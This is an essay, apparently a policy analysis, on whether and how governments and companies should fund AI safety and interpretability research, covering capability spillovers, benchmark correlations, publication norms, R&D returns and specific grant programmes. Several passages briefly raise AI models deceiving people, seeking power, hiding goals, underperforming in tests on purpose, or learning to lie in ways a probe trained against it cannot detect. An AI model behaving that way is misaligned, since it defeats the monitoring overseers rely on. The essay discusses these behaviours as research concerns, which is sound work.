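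Researchers wanted to replace attention, which compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models instead carry a running summary of the text forward, so the work grows almost in proportion to length, but they were worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why using two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a model has to recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2".

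Existing state space models did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens across a sequence, so they designed a layer called H3 to do both. One part of H3 stores recent tokens, and another multiplies signals to test whether tokens match.

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
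|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. H3 closed most of the gap to attention. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, which beat the ordinary Transformer. But a hybrid of Gated State Spaces and two attention layers reached 19.8, so most of the H3 hybrid's advantage didn't depend on the new H3 layer.

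Fu and colleagues say they drew on tasks that other researchers had proposed as a "mechanistic basis" for learning from the prompt. They also cite a different source for associative recall, and they credit linear attention, which approximates attention with less computation, with inspiring the layer and its multiplication step. Much of the speed came from a separate algorithm that runs the calculations efficiently on graphics processors.

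The follow-up drew more on interpretability. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and they used them to identify which properties of attention a replacement would need. They also cite the induction-heads research as evidence that attention uses only a small part of its computing capacity for language, which was their reason to look for a replacement. At 335 million weights, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention. All the language tests used models with fewer than a billion weights.

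Commenters on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about what to conclude. One wrote that no improvement inspired by interpretability had contributed to the best models, because extra structure built into networks rarely keeps its advantage as they grow. That now looks too dismissive. Mamba, a widely used architecture from late 2023, built on H3, and companies including Nvidia and IBM have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. But Mamba also depended on new ideas, so only a small part of the credit belongs to interpretability.

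Less formal analysis may have had a larger effect on capabilities. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, sustained study of attention, including the extreme values it produces, led to many fundamental improvements to models. The paper counts this work as interpretability, though much of it relied on intuition and trial and error. By that broad definition, the field has clearly improved capabilities, but developers would have paid for much of the work anyway.

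### Interpretability as a training tool

H3's designers borrowed an idea from research with another purpose, but more recently researchers have used interpretability to train models directly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model so that developers can trace each score to a few features. This could help them see whether the reward model rewards honesty or just confidence, but a better reward model can also make the final model more capable. The Qwen team's use of features to reduce unwanted language switching had a similarly mixed purpose.

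*Features as Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to hallucination. A strong language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades examples, and probes learn to predict its grades from another model's internal activity. Some probes locate likely false statements, and others score the second model's attempts to retract or correct them. Because probes take little compute to run, they can provide far more feedback during training than Gemini could. Customers would welcome fewer hallucinations, and developers could use the same technique to reward any other skill a probe can recognise.

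Goodfire now presents this kind of control as central to its business. Its *Intentional Design* proposes using interpretability to predict what a model would learn from a piece of data, then changing the training so that the model learns something else. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the company announced this programme along with a $150 million funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion. Goodfire says its mission is to build "safe and powerful AI". Investors evidently expect customers to pay for better models, which weakens the case for subsidising the same work.

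Training on internal signals could also make those signals less useful for monitoring. Goodfire notes that if developers simply block the direction for a concept during training, the model eventually learns another way to express it. A model trained to avoid triggering a lie-detecting probe might likewise learn to lie in ways the probe doesn't detect. In that case, the research would increase capability while weakening a safety tool.

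### Which safety scores rise with capability

*Safetywashing* offers a way to check whether a supposed measure of safety is really measuring capability. Its title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. Ren and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge.
2. They calculated the single weighted combination of scores that best separated the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
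3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, with higher meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, the rank correlation is 80%. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
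|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Calibration (Brier score) | MMLU questions | 95.5% |
| Calibration (RMS error) | MMLU questions | 20.1% |
| Bias in ambiguous situations | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | TAP | −42.8% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
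| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests studied were closely tied to capability. Whether a test tracks capability can depend as much on the measure used as on the topic. For example, two calibration scores both test whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but one of them, the Brier score, also rewards accuracy, so it improves as models become more capable.

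Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their method also compares different models, so it can't show how a particular research project would affect capability. A high correlation with capability suggests that a safety property will improve as models become stronger, with or without a subsidy. But a low correlation doesn't rule out capability spillovers. For example, research on induction heads could have led to both a better jailbreak defence and H3.

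Later studies support the general warning but complicate the details. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another. One version of the BBQ bias test seemed to measure reasoning. It includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. A model might wrongly choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks scored by another language model tended to agree with one another even when meant to measure different things.

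In other tests, some properties did not improve with greater capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest under pressure to lie. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general capability and their avoidance of dangerous actions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks, run on 134 models, measured three separate abilities. Capability is closer to a single quantity. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), one factor explained 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores.

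These correlations can change with the choice of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues at first found an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. One correlation from a small sample isn't enough reason for a funder to reject a project.

### Three positions on publication

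If the same result can help with both safety and capability, its effect depends partly on who can read it. Some researchers favour publishing by default. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought interpretability was still far from dangerous and that building a thriving academic field mattered more than avoiding some capability spillovers. Barriers to sharing would damage that field. Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes, as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they used Google's published dictionaries to test sparse autoencoders.

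Others would review each result and hold back those that help capability much more than safety. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* accepts this when researchers strongly suspect that a result would advance capabilities, but sees no reason for special caution about interpretability. However, it is hard to predict how people will use a result. A reviewer of the induction-heads paper would have had to foresee that its tasks would help others design an alternative to attention.

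Even fairly accurate reviewers would delay a lot of harmless work. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 results would seriously speed up dangerous capabilities. Reviewers who catch half of those and wrongly stop 5% of the rest would hold back 5 dangerous results and about 50 harmless ones. These rates are invented, but reviewers would face the same problem as a monitor that looks for rare attacks.

A more cautious approach is to share sensitive findings only among vetted people who promise not to use them to build stronger models. One LessWrong commenter wanted this for research that locates the optimisation algorithms inside a network, which could bring large gains in both safety and capability. The findings would then be a club good. Careless developers outside the club would be unable to use the findings to strengthen their models, but also unable to make their models safer with them. The club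 would also need a way to hold members to their promises when they change jobs.

Publishing by default and reviewing the exceptions seems best for most interpretability research, because the known capability gains are modest and open publication has exposed serious errors. Restricted sharing makes more sense when a finding would clearly be very useful for training stronger models.

### Is the extra push too small to matter?

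A common reply to the whole objection is that companies already spend so much on capability research that a little unintended help makes no difference. For a rough test, suppose the industry devotes about 6% of its research computing to safety, as Anthropic does, and a quarter of safety research also works as capability research. Doubling safety research would then increase capability research by 0.25 × 6/94, or about 1.6%.

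Whether a 1.6% increase in capability research matters depends on how well safety research works. At the minimum effectiveness Jones suggested, doubling safety research lowers the risk by only 0.7%. If risk rises in proportion to capability research, total risk then rises by about 0.9% after the spillover. If safety research is ten times as effective, doubling it lowers the risk by 6.7%, and total risk still falls by about 5% after the spillover.

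So the reply works if safety research is reasonably effective. If the research is barely effective, its spillover into capabilities could make it harmful, but there would be little reason to fund it anyway.

One weakness of the reply is its assumption that an idea's value depends on its cost. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that a single cheap discovery could improve every developer's models, even if most such discoveries lead nowhere. Another argued that interpretability would do more for capability than for safety, because more people work on capability and its problems are easier. A third replied that one more way to make models stronger adds little if many already exist, whereas a workable safety method could be very valuable if such methods are rare. This argument is persuasive for minor improvements to training, but less so for something that removes a bottleneck, as a replacement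 for attention that needs less compute might.

### Which projects deserve a subsidy

The strongest candidates for funding are projects on safety properties that don't improve as models get more capable and that developers have little commercial reason to improve. Such projects might study whether models stay honest under pressure, detect when models deliberately underperform in tests, or check whether probes still work after developers train models against them. These projects could also advance capabilities, but a general study of how models learn is more likely to suggest a better architecture.

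Research on hallucination or general helpfulness is a weaker candidate for public funding. It may prevent real harm, but customers already reward it, and many of the same techniques make models more capable. A subsidy would probably replace some private spending and also speed up capabilities work.

Exploratory research into how models work is the difficult case. Companies have less reason to pay for general discoveries, but this kind of research also led to the discovery of induction heads. One side of the LessWrong debate wanted interpretability research to focus on models' values, so that most of the useful results would concern safety. The other side replied that broad research is more likely to reveal problems nobody thought to look for. Because developers understand so little about their models, a funder should support some of both, and ask for a review before publication when a result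 directly suggests how to train a stronger model.

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. For a new safety method, a funder can ask for a more direct test that measures the same model's safety and capability before and after the method is applied. If the method makes the model more honest and leaves its mathematics and programming scores unchanged, the immediate capability spillover is probably small. If all the scores rise, a developer may be willing to pay for the method.

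## Should taxpayers pay for it?

Governments pay for much of the world's basic science because private investors can't collect most of its value. The same reasoning applies to safety research that every developer can use but none can profit from. In other fields, economists find that public research returns several dollars for each dollar spent, though none of their studies covers AI safety. A government could waste the money by replacing what companies would have spent anyway or by backing an approach that doesn't work.

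### What public money could buy

Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) told a US House committee on behalf of the Institute for Progress (IFP) that the case for government funding depends less on that total than on what the money buys. Companies naturally spend more time looking for commercial uses than working out in general how models make decisions. He listed interpretability first among four priorities, ahead of defensive cybersecurity, better benchmarks and ways to train models without exposing private data.

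Watney wanted an interpretability programme on the scale of the Human Genome Project, though he called the analogy imperfect. People share nearly all of their genome, so one map was useful to every later biologist. But developers replace their models often, and a dictionary of features for one model is of little use for the next. Paulo and Belrose found that even two training runs on the same model produce different lists of features. A government would therefore have to keep paying for new dictionaries, even if it could pay for the method of making them only once.

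Public money could also fund research that is independent of the companies whose models it evaluates. Watney told the committee that developers can choose benchmarks, or ways of running them, that make their models look best. He suggested copying the Face Recognition Vendor Test, in which the US standards agency NIST ranks companies' products on a public leaderboard. But a grant doesn't give a researcher access to a closed model, so he also asked agencies to work out how developers could share models with outside testers, and who would bear the cost. Some of his other proposals would make the research less independent. He wanted company experts on the panels that review grant applications, and programmes that agencies and companies fund jointly. Agencies need that expertise, but companies would gain some influence over research that might embarrass them.

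Grants to universities also train researchers. A company that teaches someone general skills loses the benefit when that person leaves for a competitor, but a government still benefits as long as the researcher stays in the country. Governments can also wait longer for results. According to Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, about a third of the US government's research and development spending goes to basic research, compared with 7% of the private sector's.

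Bau and colleagues made a different case in March 2025, in a paper meant to inform the US government's AI Action Plan. They argued that the country that understands AI will dominate it. They compared today's closed developers to AOL, which controlled internet access for millions of people but lost out to companies such as Google that made the web easier to understand. The paper asked for sustained grants, computing power reserved for interpretability researchers, and a NIST working group to write standards for access to models' internal computations.

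This argument for public money partly undermines itself. If understanding models wins the market, investors have good reason to pay for it, as they already do at Goodfire. And if researchers publish what they learn, other countries can use it too. The proposal for a common standard is more convincing. Bau and colleagues point out that uncertain access discourages anyone from investing heavily in tools for studying other companies' models, and no single company can set a standard for the whole industry.

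### What public research has returned in other fields

It is hard to measure what public research achieves, because governments tend to fund promising areas, and those areas would have attracted companies anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, got around this by using a rule at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research:

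1. Expert panels score grant applications. Each NIH institute then funds them in order of rank until its money runs out.
2. The researchers took the applications within 25 places of each cut-off. Projects this close to the line differ little in quality, so which side they fall on is largely luck.
3. On average, half of these applications get funded. If a research area has ten of them and seven get funded, the area has received two more grants than expected. At an average of $1.6 million each, that is a windfall of $3.2 million.
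4. The researchers then compared how many patents companies later obtained in areas with larger and smaller windfalls.

Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more company patents. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.3. A comparison that used all the variation in funding, instead of only the windfalls, gave 3.6 with a smaller margin of error. More than half of the additional patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for. Using an estimate of the value of drug-industry patents based on stock prices, the researchers valued the gain at about $30 million for each $10 million spent, which they consider an upper bound.

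One programme may not be typical of public research, as Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore examined the whole US economy in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They identified major changes since the Second World War in the budgets Congress approved for five large research agencies, keeping only those that had little to do with the state of the economy. They then tracked business productivity for up to 15 years after each change.

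Fieldhouse and Mertens find that more government money for civilian research raised US productivity, but the gain became clear only after 8 to 15 years. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they estimate a return of 140–210%. A return in that range can be roughly calculated from the stock of past research, which economists treat as capital that slowly loses value. The US government's civilian research capital has averaged 3.9% of GDP, so increasing it by 1% costs 0.039% of GDP. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that this raises output by about 0.06% of GDP, so each extra dollar of research capital adds around $1.50 of output a year once its effects arrive.

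They found no clear gain in productivity from defence research. One possible reason is that much of it is secret, so few companies can build on it. Defence money also goes more to developing products than to basic research, and its benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about running interpretability research as a classified national project.

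From these and other studies, Clancy concludes that an additional dollar of government research brings $2–5 in economic growth. The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious. Its *Research Agenda* says that estimates differ wildly depending on the method and data, and that researchers seldom establish what would have happened without the money. It also criticizes researchers for mostly counting things like patents, publications and financial returns.

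That last problem is especially serious for safety research. If interpretability prevents a disaster, the success won't show up as a patent, and productivity statistics will just look normal. The studies are good evidence that public agencies can find research with large benefits for people who didn't pay for it, but we can't use them to estimate how large the benefits of interpretability would be.

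### Would developers simply spend less?

A grant for research that developers would have funded anyway only saves them money. In the five-developer example, each developer gains 100 ln(G) million dollars from G million dollars of shared research, so together they stop spending at $100 million. If the government gives $50 million to independent researchers, the developers still want a total of $100 million, so they cut their own spending to $50 million and the amount of research stays the same. Only a grant of more than $100 million increases it, because at that point the developers have already cut their spending to zero.

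The public's benefit in that example was 500 ln(G). The following table compares several grants with no grant at all, in millions of dollars:

| Grant | Developers' spending | Total research | Added benefit to the public | Added benefit minus grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | −50 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 150 | 0 | 150 | 203 | 53 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 | 805 | 305 |

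The public gets its money back only if the grant reaches about 130, so a programme smaller than that is worse than none. Watney made a related complaint about a real programme, OpenAI's offer of $1 million in grants for research on defensive cybersecurity, which he thought was orders of magnitude too small to influence the field.

The example treats all safety research as interchangeable, which makes crowding out look worse than it is. If the grant of 50 pays for work that no developer would do, total research rises by the full 50. Delaney and colleagues named several such topics, including the safety of interacting AI systems. Real companies also need their own researchers to apply what others discover, so they wouldn't cut their spending to zero.

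Public research money often seems to attract private money. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years and a large sample of French firms. To test whether public money caused the private spending, they used changes in defence budgets, which depend more on wars and elections than on how an industry is doing. Aerospace relies on defence money far more than textiles do, so if private research grows faster in aerospace than in textiles after defence budgets jump, the public money is a likely cause.

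"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5–6% more of their own money on research. It estimates that $3.0 billion of public money in the US aerospace industry in 2002 led companies to spend an additional $1.9 billion. The paper suggests that public projects may pay for laboratories and training that companies can also use, which makes some private projects profitable. A public computing cluster for interpretability, or a free set of dictionaries for an open model, could likewise make some start-ups' projects profitable.

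Other estimates are lower. Moretti and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed, and Fieldhouse and Mertens found that private research rose only slightly after civilian research budgets increased. *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), from ITIF, a think tank that favours such increases, cites a study in which each dollar given to firms led to $1.70 of research in total. The report puts the typical gain at only 10 to 30 cents on top of each public dollar when the money goes to universities and government laboratories. Much of the public money for interpretability would probably go to universities, so the lower range is a better guide.

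The more serious problem is a shortage of people. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending is salaries and that the number of scientists changes slowly. Much of any increase in government spending therefore goes to higher pay for existing researchers. Companies that receive no public money have to match that pay, so they can afford less research. He estimated that the usual measures of how well research subsidies work could be 30–50% too high.

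This finding matters most for the study by Moretti and colleagues, which measured private spending in dollars, because that spending can rise when researchers cost more. The studies by Azoulay and colleagues and by Fieldhouse and Mertens compared public dollars with patents and productivity, so their estimates already reflect any money that went into higher pay.

Interpretability is a small field, so a large grant could easily bid up salaries. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers and a new programme hires 200. If 50 are new to the field and 150 come from companies, the field grows by 5%, although the programme looks like a 20% expansion. Some of those 150 moves could still be worthwhile. If a researcher moves from a company that keeps its results secret to a university that publishes them, many more people can use the work, even if the researcher does no more of it than before.

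The shortage should also ease with time. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in civilian research budgets eventually led to more science and engineering doctorates and more working researchers. This is another reason to increase the budget steadily and to pay for training.

### Should the companies pay instead?

Anthropic took in more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026. It seems unfair to ask taxpayers to pay for making its products safe, and they don't usually pay for a chemical company's safety measures. The usual ways to make a company bear the cost of its risks are liability, which makes it pay for the harm it causes, and regulation, which makes it take precautions.

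Liability works well for ordinary harms. If a company expects to compensate every customer its chatbot misleads, it has a reason to fix the chatbot. But a catastrophe could leave nobody alive to sue, and even if people survived, the company might not have enough money to pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $200 billion has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company can't lose more than its $200 billion, so its expected loss is only $2 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

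Liability also does little about free-riding. In the five-developer example, suppose courts could make the developers bear all of the public's losses, divided equally. Each developer would then gain 200 ln(G) from safety research instead of 100 ln(G), so total spending would rise from 100 to 200. That is still only a fifth of the 1,000 that would be best for everyone, because a developer that makes a discovery can't charge the other four for the accidents it helps them avoid.

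Watney told Congress that "governance is downstream of technological feasibility". A regulator can require developers to test for hidden goals only if somebody knows how. If nobody does, companies will run whatever test exists and report that they passed. Rules can create demand for better methods, but companies will look for the cheapest way to comply, which is seldom basic research.

These limits suggest that developers should pay to apply known methods to their own models, since this is part of making the product and regulators can require it. Public money makes more sense for inventing general methods and for checking companies' claims. A government could recover that money through a tax on frontier developers. In the table above, a grant of 150 saves the developers 100, so taxing them 100 would leave them no worse off than before and reduce the cost to other taxpayers to 50. A public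 body could still decide which research to fund.

### The dispute over whether interpretability will deliver

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that because nobody can see how models reach their answers, it is hard to find out whether they have learned to deceive people or seek power, and hard to convince sceptics that they might. Amodei wrote that understanding models could also let companies use AI for decisions the law requires them to explain, and help biologists understand the patterns found by models that predict protein structure. He hoped for something like "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

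Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct a model's computation from its parts, such as features and circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because of a flawed basic assumption. As evidence of growing doubt, they cited Google DeepMind's announcement that it was giving such work a lower priority. That overstates the change, since DeepMind's team had lowered the priority of only one method, sparse autoencoders.

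The results since then don't fully support either side. OpenAI's explanation of emergent misalignment and Anthropic's experiment on recognising tests both gave insight into AI behaviour, so "failed" is too strong. But nobody has a tool that can reliably determine whether a model is safe. Amodei's timetable also warrants caution because his company, Anthropic, has more invested in this research than any other.

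A government doesn't have to know who is right before it spends anything. Suppose a $1 billion programme would be worth $10 billion to the public if it succeeded. With a one-in-five chance of success, its expected value is $2 billion, so it is a good investment even though it will probably fail. The dispute still matters, because with a one-in-twenty chance the expected value would be $0.5 billion, less than the programme costs.

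Medical research has been worthwhile despite a low rate of success. Azoulay and colleagues found that even after 20 years, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug. The NIH could accept that rate because it spread its money over thousands of projects. A safety programme could likewise support work on circuits, probes, written reasoning and control of untrusted models, and keep each grant small until the approach has beaten a simpler alternative. It should also pay for these comparisons, since a negative result from a well-run comparison can save every developer money.

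Some critics of mechanistic interpretability might still object that it would take money from better kinds of safety research. That objection is about how to divide a safety budget, and it doesn't weaken the case for having one, because the other kinds of research can suffer from free-riding too.

### Slow grants and unstable budgets

Public research takes time to pay off. The productivity gains that Fieldhouse and Mertens measured took 8 to 15 years to become clear, and Clancy puts the usual delay between basic science and technology at about 20 years. If AI systems become dangerous within five years, research with that delay will pay off too late.

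Interpretability has moved much faster than medicine because its results are software and ideas that other researchers can try the same week, without factories or clinical trials. Sparse autoencoders spread to developers on two continents within three years. Still, a doctoral student who starts in 2026 may not finish until 2031. A grant can also tie researchers to a plan after the evidence has changed. DeepMind's team stopped focusing on sparse autoencoders soon after its own tests went badly, but a university group with a five-year grant to scale them up might have had to continue.

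Public money can be unreliable too. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic science outside medicine, received about $8.8 billion in each of the 2025 and 2026 budgets. For 2027, the president asked for $4.0 billion, a cut of 55%, as Liu (2026) reports in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. The request is about a quarter of what Anthropic earned in six months. A researcher at the University of North Carolina told Liu that a lack of funding had already limited his computer science department to recruiting three graduate researchers.

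Congress decides how much to spend, whatever the president requests. In July 2026, members of the House science committee questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about the cuts. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. When the lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up, he said he didn't know the details.

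The $5 billion in that headline is for using AI in science, including datasets, research awards and facilities, not for a safety programme. A government can spend heavily on AI research without funding much safety research.

The committee also discussed a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which projects receive grants. Thousands of scientists have objected to it. Kratsios said that the current system produces too few groundbreaking ideas and that awards would still depend on merit. The rule would weaken one of the main arguments for publicly funding safety research, which is that it leaves researchers free to criticise AI companies. Researchers who depend on appointees for their next grant may be less free to criticise a company or policy that the government favours.

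Company money is no more dependable, though. OpenAI promised computing power for safety in 2023, then disbanded the team that was meant to use it. Interpretability research has relied so heavily on Anthropic that a change of plan there could damage the field as much as a cut at the NSF. Public and private budgets are less likely to collapse together than either is to collapse alone, which is a reason to have both. A government can also commit several years of money at the start, so that a bad budget doesn't end projects halfway through.

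### Why should one country pay when everyone benefits?

Published research crosses borders. Moretti and colleagues found that when one government spent more on research in an industry, foreign companies in that industry did too. For example, more public research in the US chemical industry led to more private research in the German one. So if one country pays for interpretability research, foreign developers can use the results, which gives each country a reason to wait for another to pay.

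A country gains by paying for the research alone if the benefit it receives is greater than the cost. If it receives 25% of the worldwide benefit, that worldwide benefit must be more than four times the cost, and if it receives 1%, more than a hundred times.

Charles Jones's figures show how much size matters. On his baseline assumptions, a $1 billion safety programme lowers the chance of human extinction by about 0.12 in a million. If we value every life at $10 million, the programme is worth the following amounts:

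| Whose lives count | Jones's baseline | Research three times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| A country of 5 million people | $6 million | $18 million |
| United States (340 million) | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| World (8 billion) | $9.6 billion | $28.8 billion |

On the baseline assumptions, the programme's benefit to the world is almost ten times its cost, but its benefit to Americans is less than half its cost, so a purely self-interested United States wouldn't fund it. If the research is three times as effective, the United States gains even if no other country contributes. The small country would never fund the programme alone, but it might reasonably contribute a few million dollars. The table uses a US value for every life. Governments in poorer countries usually use a lower value, which would reduce the total worldwide benefit and raise the US share of it.

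A large country also gets back some of what it spends. Clancy points out that when one firm's research benefits other firms in the same country, the government collects part of their gain in tax. US federal taxes have averaged about 17% of GDP. At that rate, a dollar of research that adds $2 to the economy returns 34 cents to the government, and one that adds $5 returns 85 cents. The country also keeps many of the people it trains. Several frontier developers are based in the United States, so American researchers can more easily work with them, which gives the country another reason to pay.

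A country that pays for AI safety research should want foreigners to use it, even if they contribute nothing. If a careless developer abroad adopts an American safety method, Americans are safer too, because a catastrophe could reach them from anywhere. In the earlier example with one careless developer and four careful ones, adoption by the careless one reduced the total risk more than adoption by the other four. Most other research doesn't benefit the funding country in this way. When a German company learns from American chemistry, for example, Americans gain little and may face a stronger competitor.

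This conflicts with Bau and colleagues' case for national dominance. A government that funds interpretability to get ahead of China will be tempted to withhold the best results from other countries, and would then lose much of the protection it had paid for. It may have good reason to restrict findings that could make models more capable. But a large country does better to fund and publish most methods of detecting and explaining dangerous behaviour, though if it counts only the benefits to its own citizens, it will still spend much less than would be best for the world.

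## Which ways of paying for it work best?

Different kinds of safety research need different kinds of funding. Grants suit exploratory work because nobody can specify the result in advance. Matching developers' spending gets more research from the same public budget, and a levy can make developers bear the cost. Prizes and advance purchase commitments are effective only if someone can test whether a method succeeds. Most existing programmes began in 2025 or 2026 and are too new to judge by results, so they can be compared mainly by their design.

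| Way of paying | Who chooses the work | Who bears the cost | When researchers get the money | Are the results open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled grants | Reviewers appointed by the fund | All the donors | After months | If the grant requires it |
| Government programme | An agency | Taxpayers | After months or longer | If the contract requires it |
| Large philanthropic grant | The donor picks a team, and the team picks its projects | The donor | After weeks | Mostly up to the team |
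| Company credits | Researchers propose and the company approves | The company | Never, since they get computing instead | Mostly up to the researchers |
| Matching | Developers | Developers and taxpayers | When developers spend | If only published work qualifies |
| Prize | The sponsor sets the goal and entrants choose the method | Entrants, until one wins | After success | If winners have to publish |
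| Promise to buy | The buyer sets the specification | Investors, until the product works | After success | Usually not |
| Levy on developers | A public board | Developers and their customers | After legislation | If the board requires it |
| Mutual insurer | Its members | Its members | Once the insurer exists | Often only to members |

### Pooled grants

A pooled fund takes money from several donors and lets one organisation choose the projects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs one called the Alignment Project. It funds alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round. The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers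 include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropies and government bodies in Canada and Australia.

AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals, and 60 won funding. At the average award of about £450,000, funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost about £18 million more. Money seems to have been scarcer than people with plausible ideas, at least among university researchers.

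Some winning projects are unlikely to attract much company money. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives to study how to control AI systems, including by deciding what the systems remember. Another award, to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, is closer to commercial research. They are testing a training algorithm whose outcomes should be easier to predict. They will also test whether a change to the attention layers speeds up training and improves performance, which would be a capability spillover from a safety grant.

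The fund's plans have been hard to predict. When the UK's science ministry announced the awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. In October, the government promised AISI another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. AISI also has to pay for its own testing, so this money doesn't guarantee a second round.

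The first round also seems to have run late. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* listed an application deadline of 10 September 2025, with decisions due in November. The government announced the winners on 20 February, more than five months after the deadline, though applicants may have heard sooner.

### Government research programmes

In 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, launched AI Forge, a programme covering interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to deliberate attack. NSF says that frontier companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose 15 research challenges, which the programme will revisit every six months.

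GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, published by the company that runs the programme's website, explains how universities compete:

1. Each US university may submit one short proposal per cycle, addressing one challenge.
2. A governing council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a pitch day, and then chooses the winners.
3. Winners get funding for 12 months. In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, not counting cloud computing.
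4. The teams demonstrate their results to the council.

Short projects and frequent revisions make it less likely that researchers will be tied to a method that no longer looks promising. But a year is too short to train a doctoral student, and a university with several strong interpretability groups can enter only one. Project leaders must also be US citizens or permanent residents.

The rules on openness are better than we might expect from a defence programme. In June, DARPA's *Request for Information* (2026) said that participants would share their results with one another, "preferably" under an open licence. That could have made the results a club good, available only to participants. The later rules ask for a licence that lets anyone reuse the work, including foreign developers.

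Universities were keen to take part. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to the request. However, the programme's website showed no active projects in late August, and DARPA's page listed no awards in late October. The programme is also small. NSF's *Super Intelligence* reports that the foundation invests more than $700 million a year in AI research of all kinds, and ten projects at the maximum price would cost $15 million, about 2% of that.

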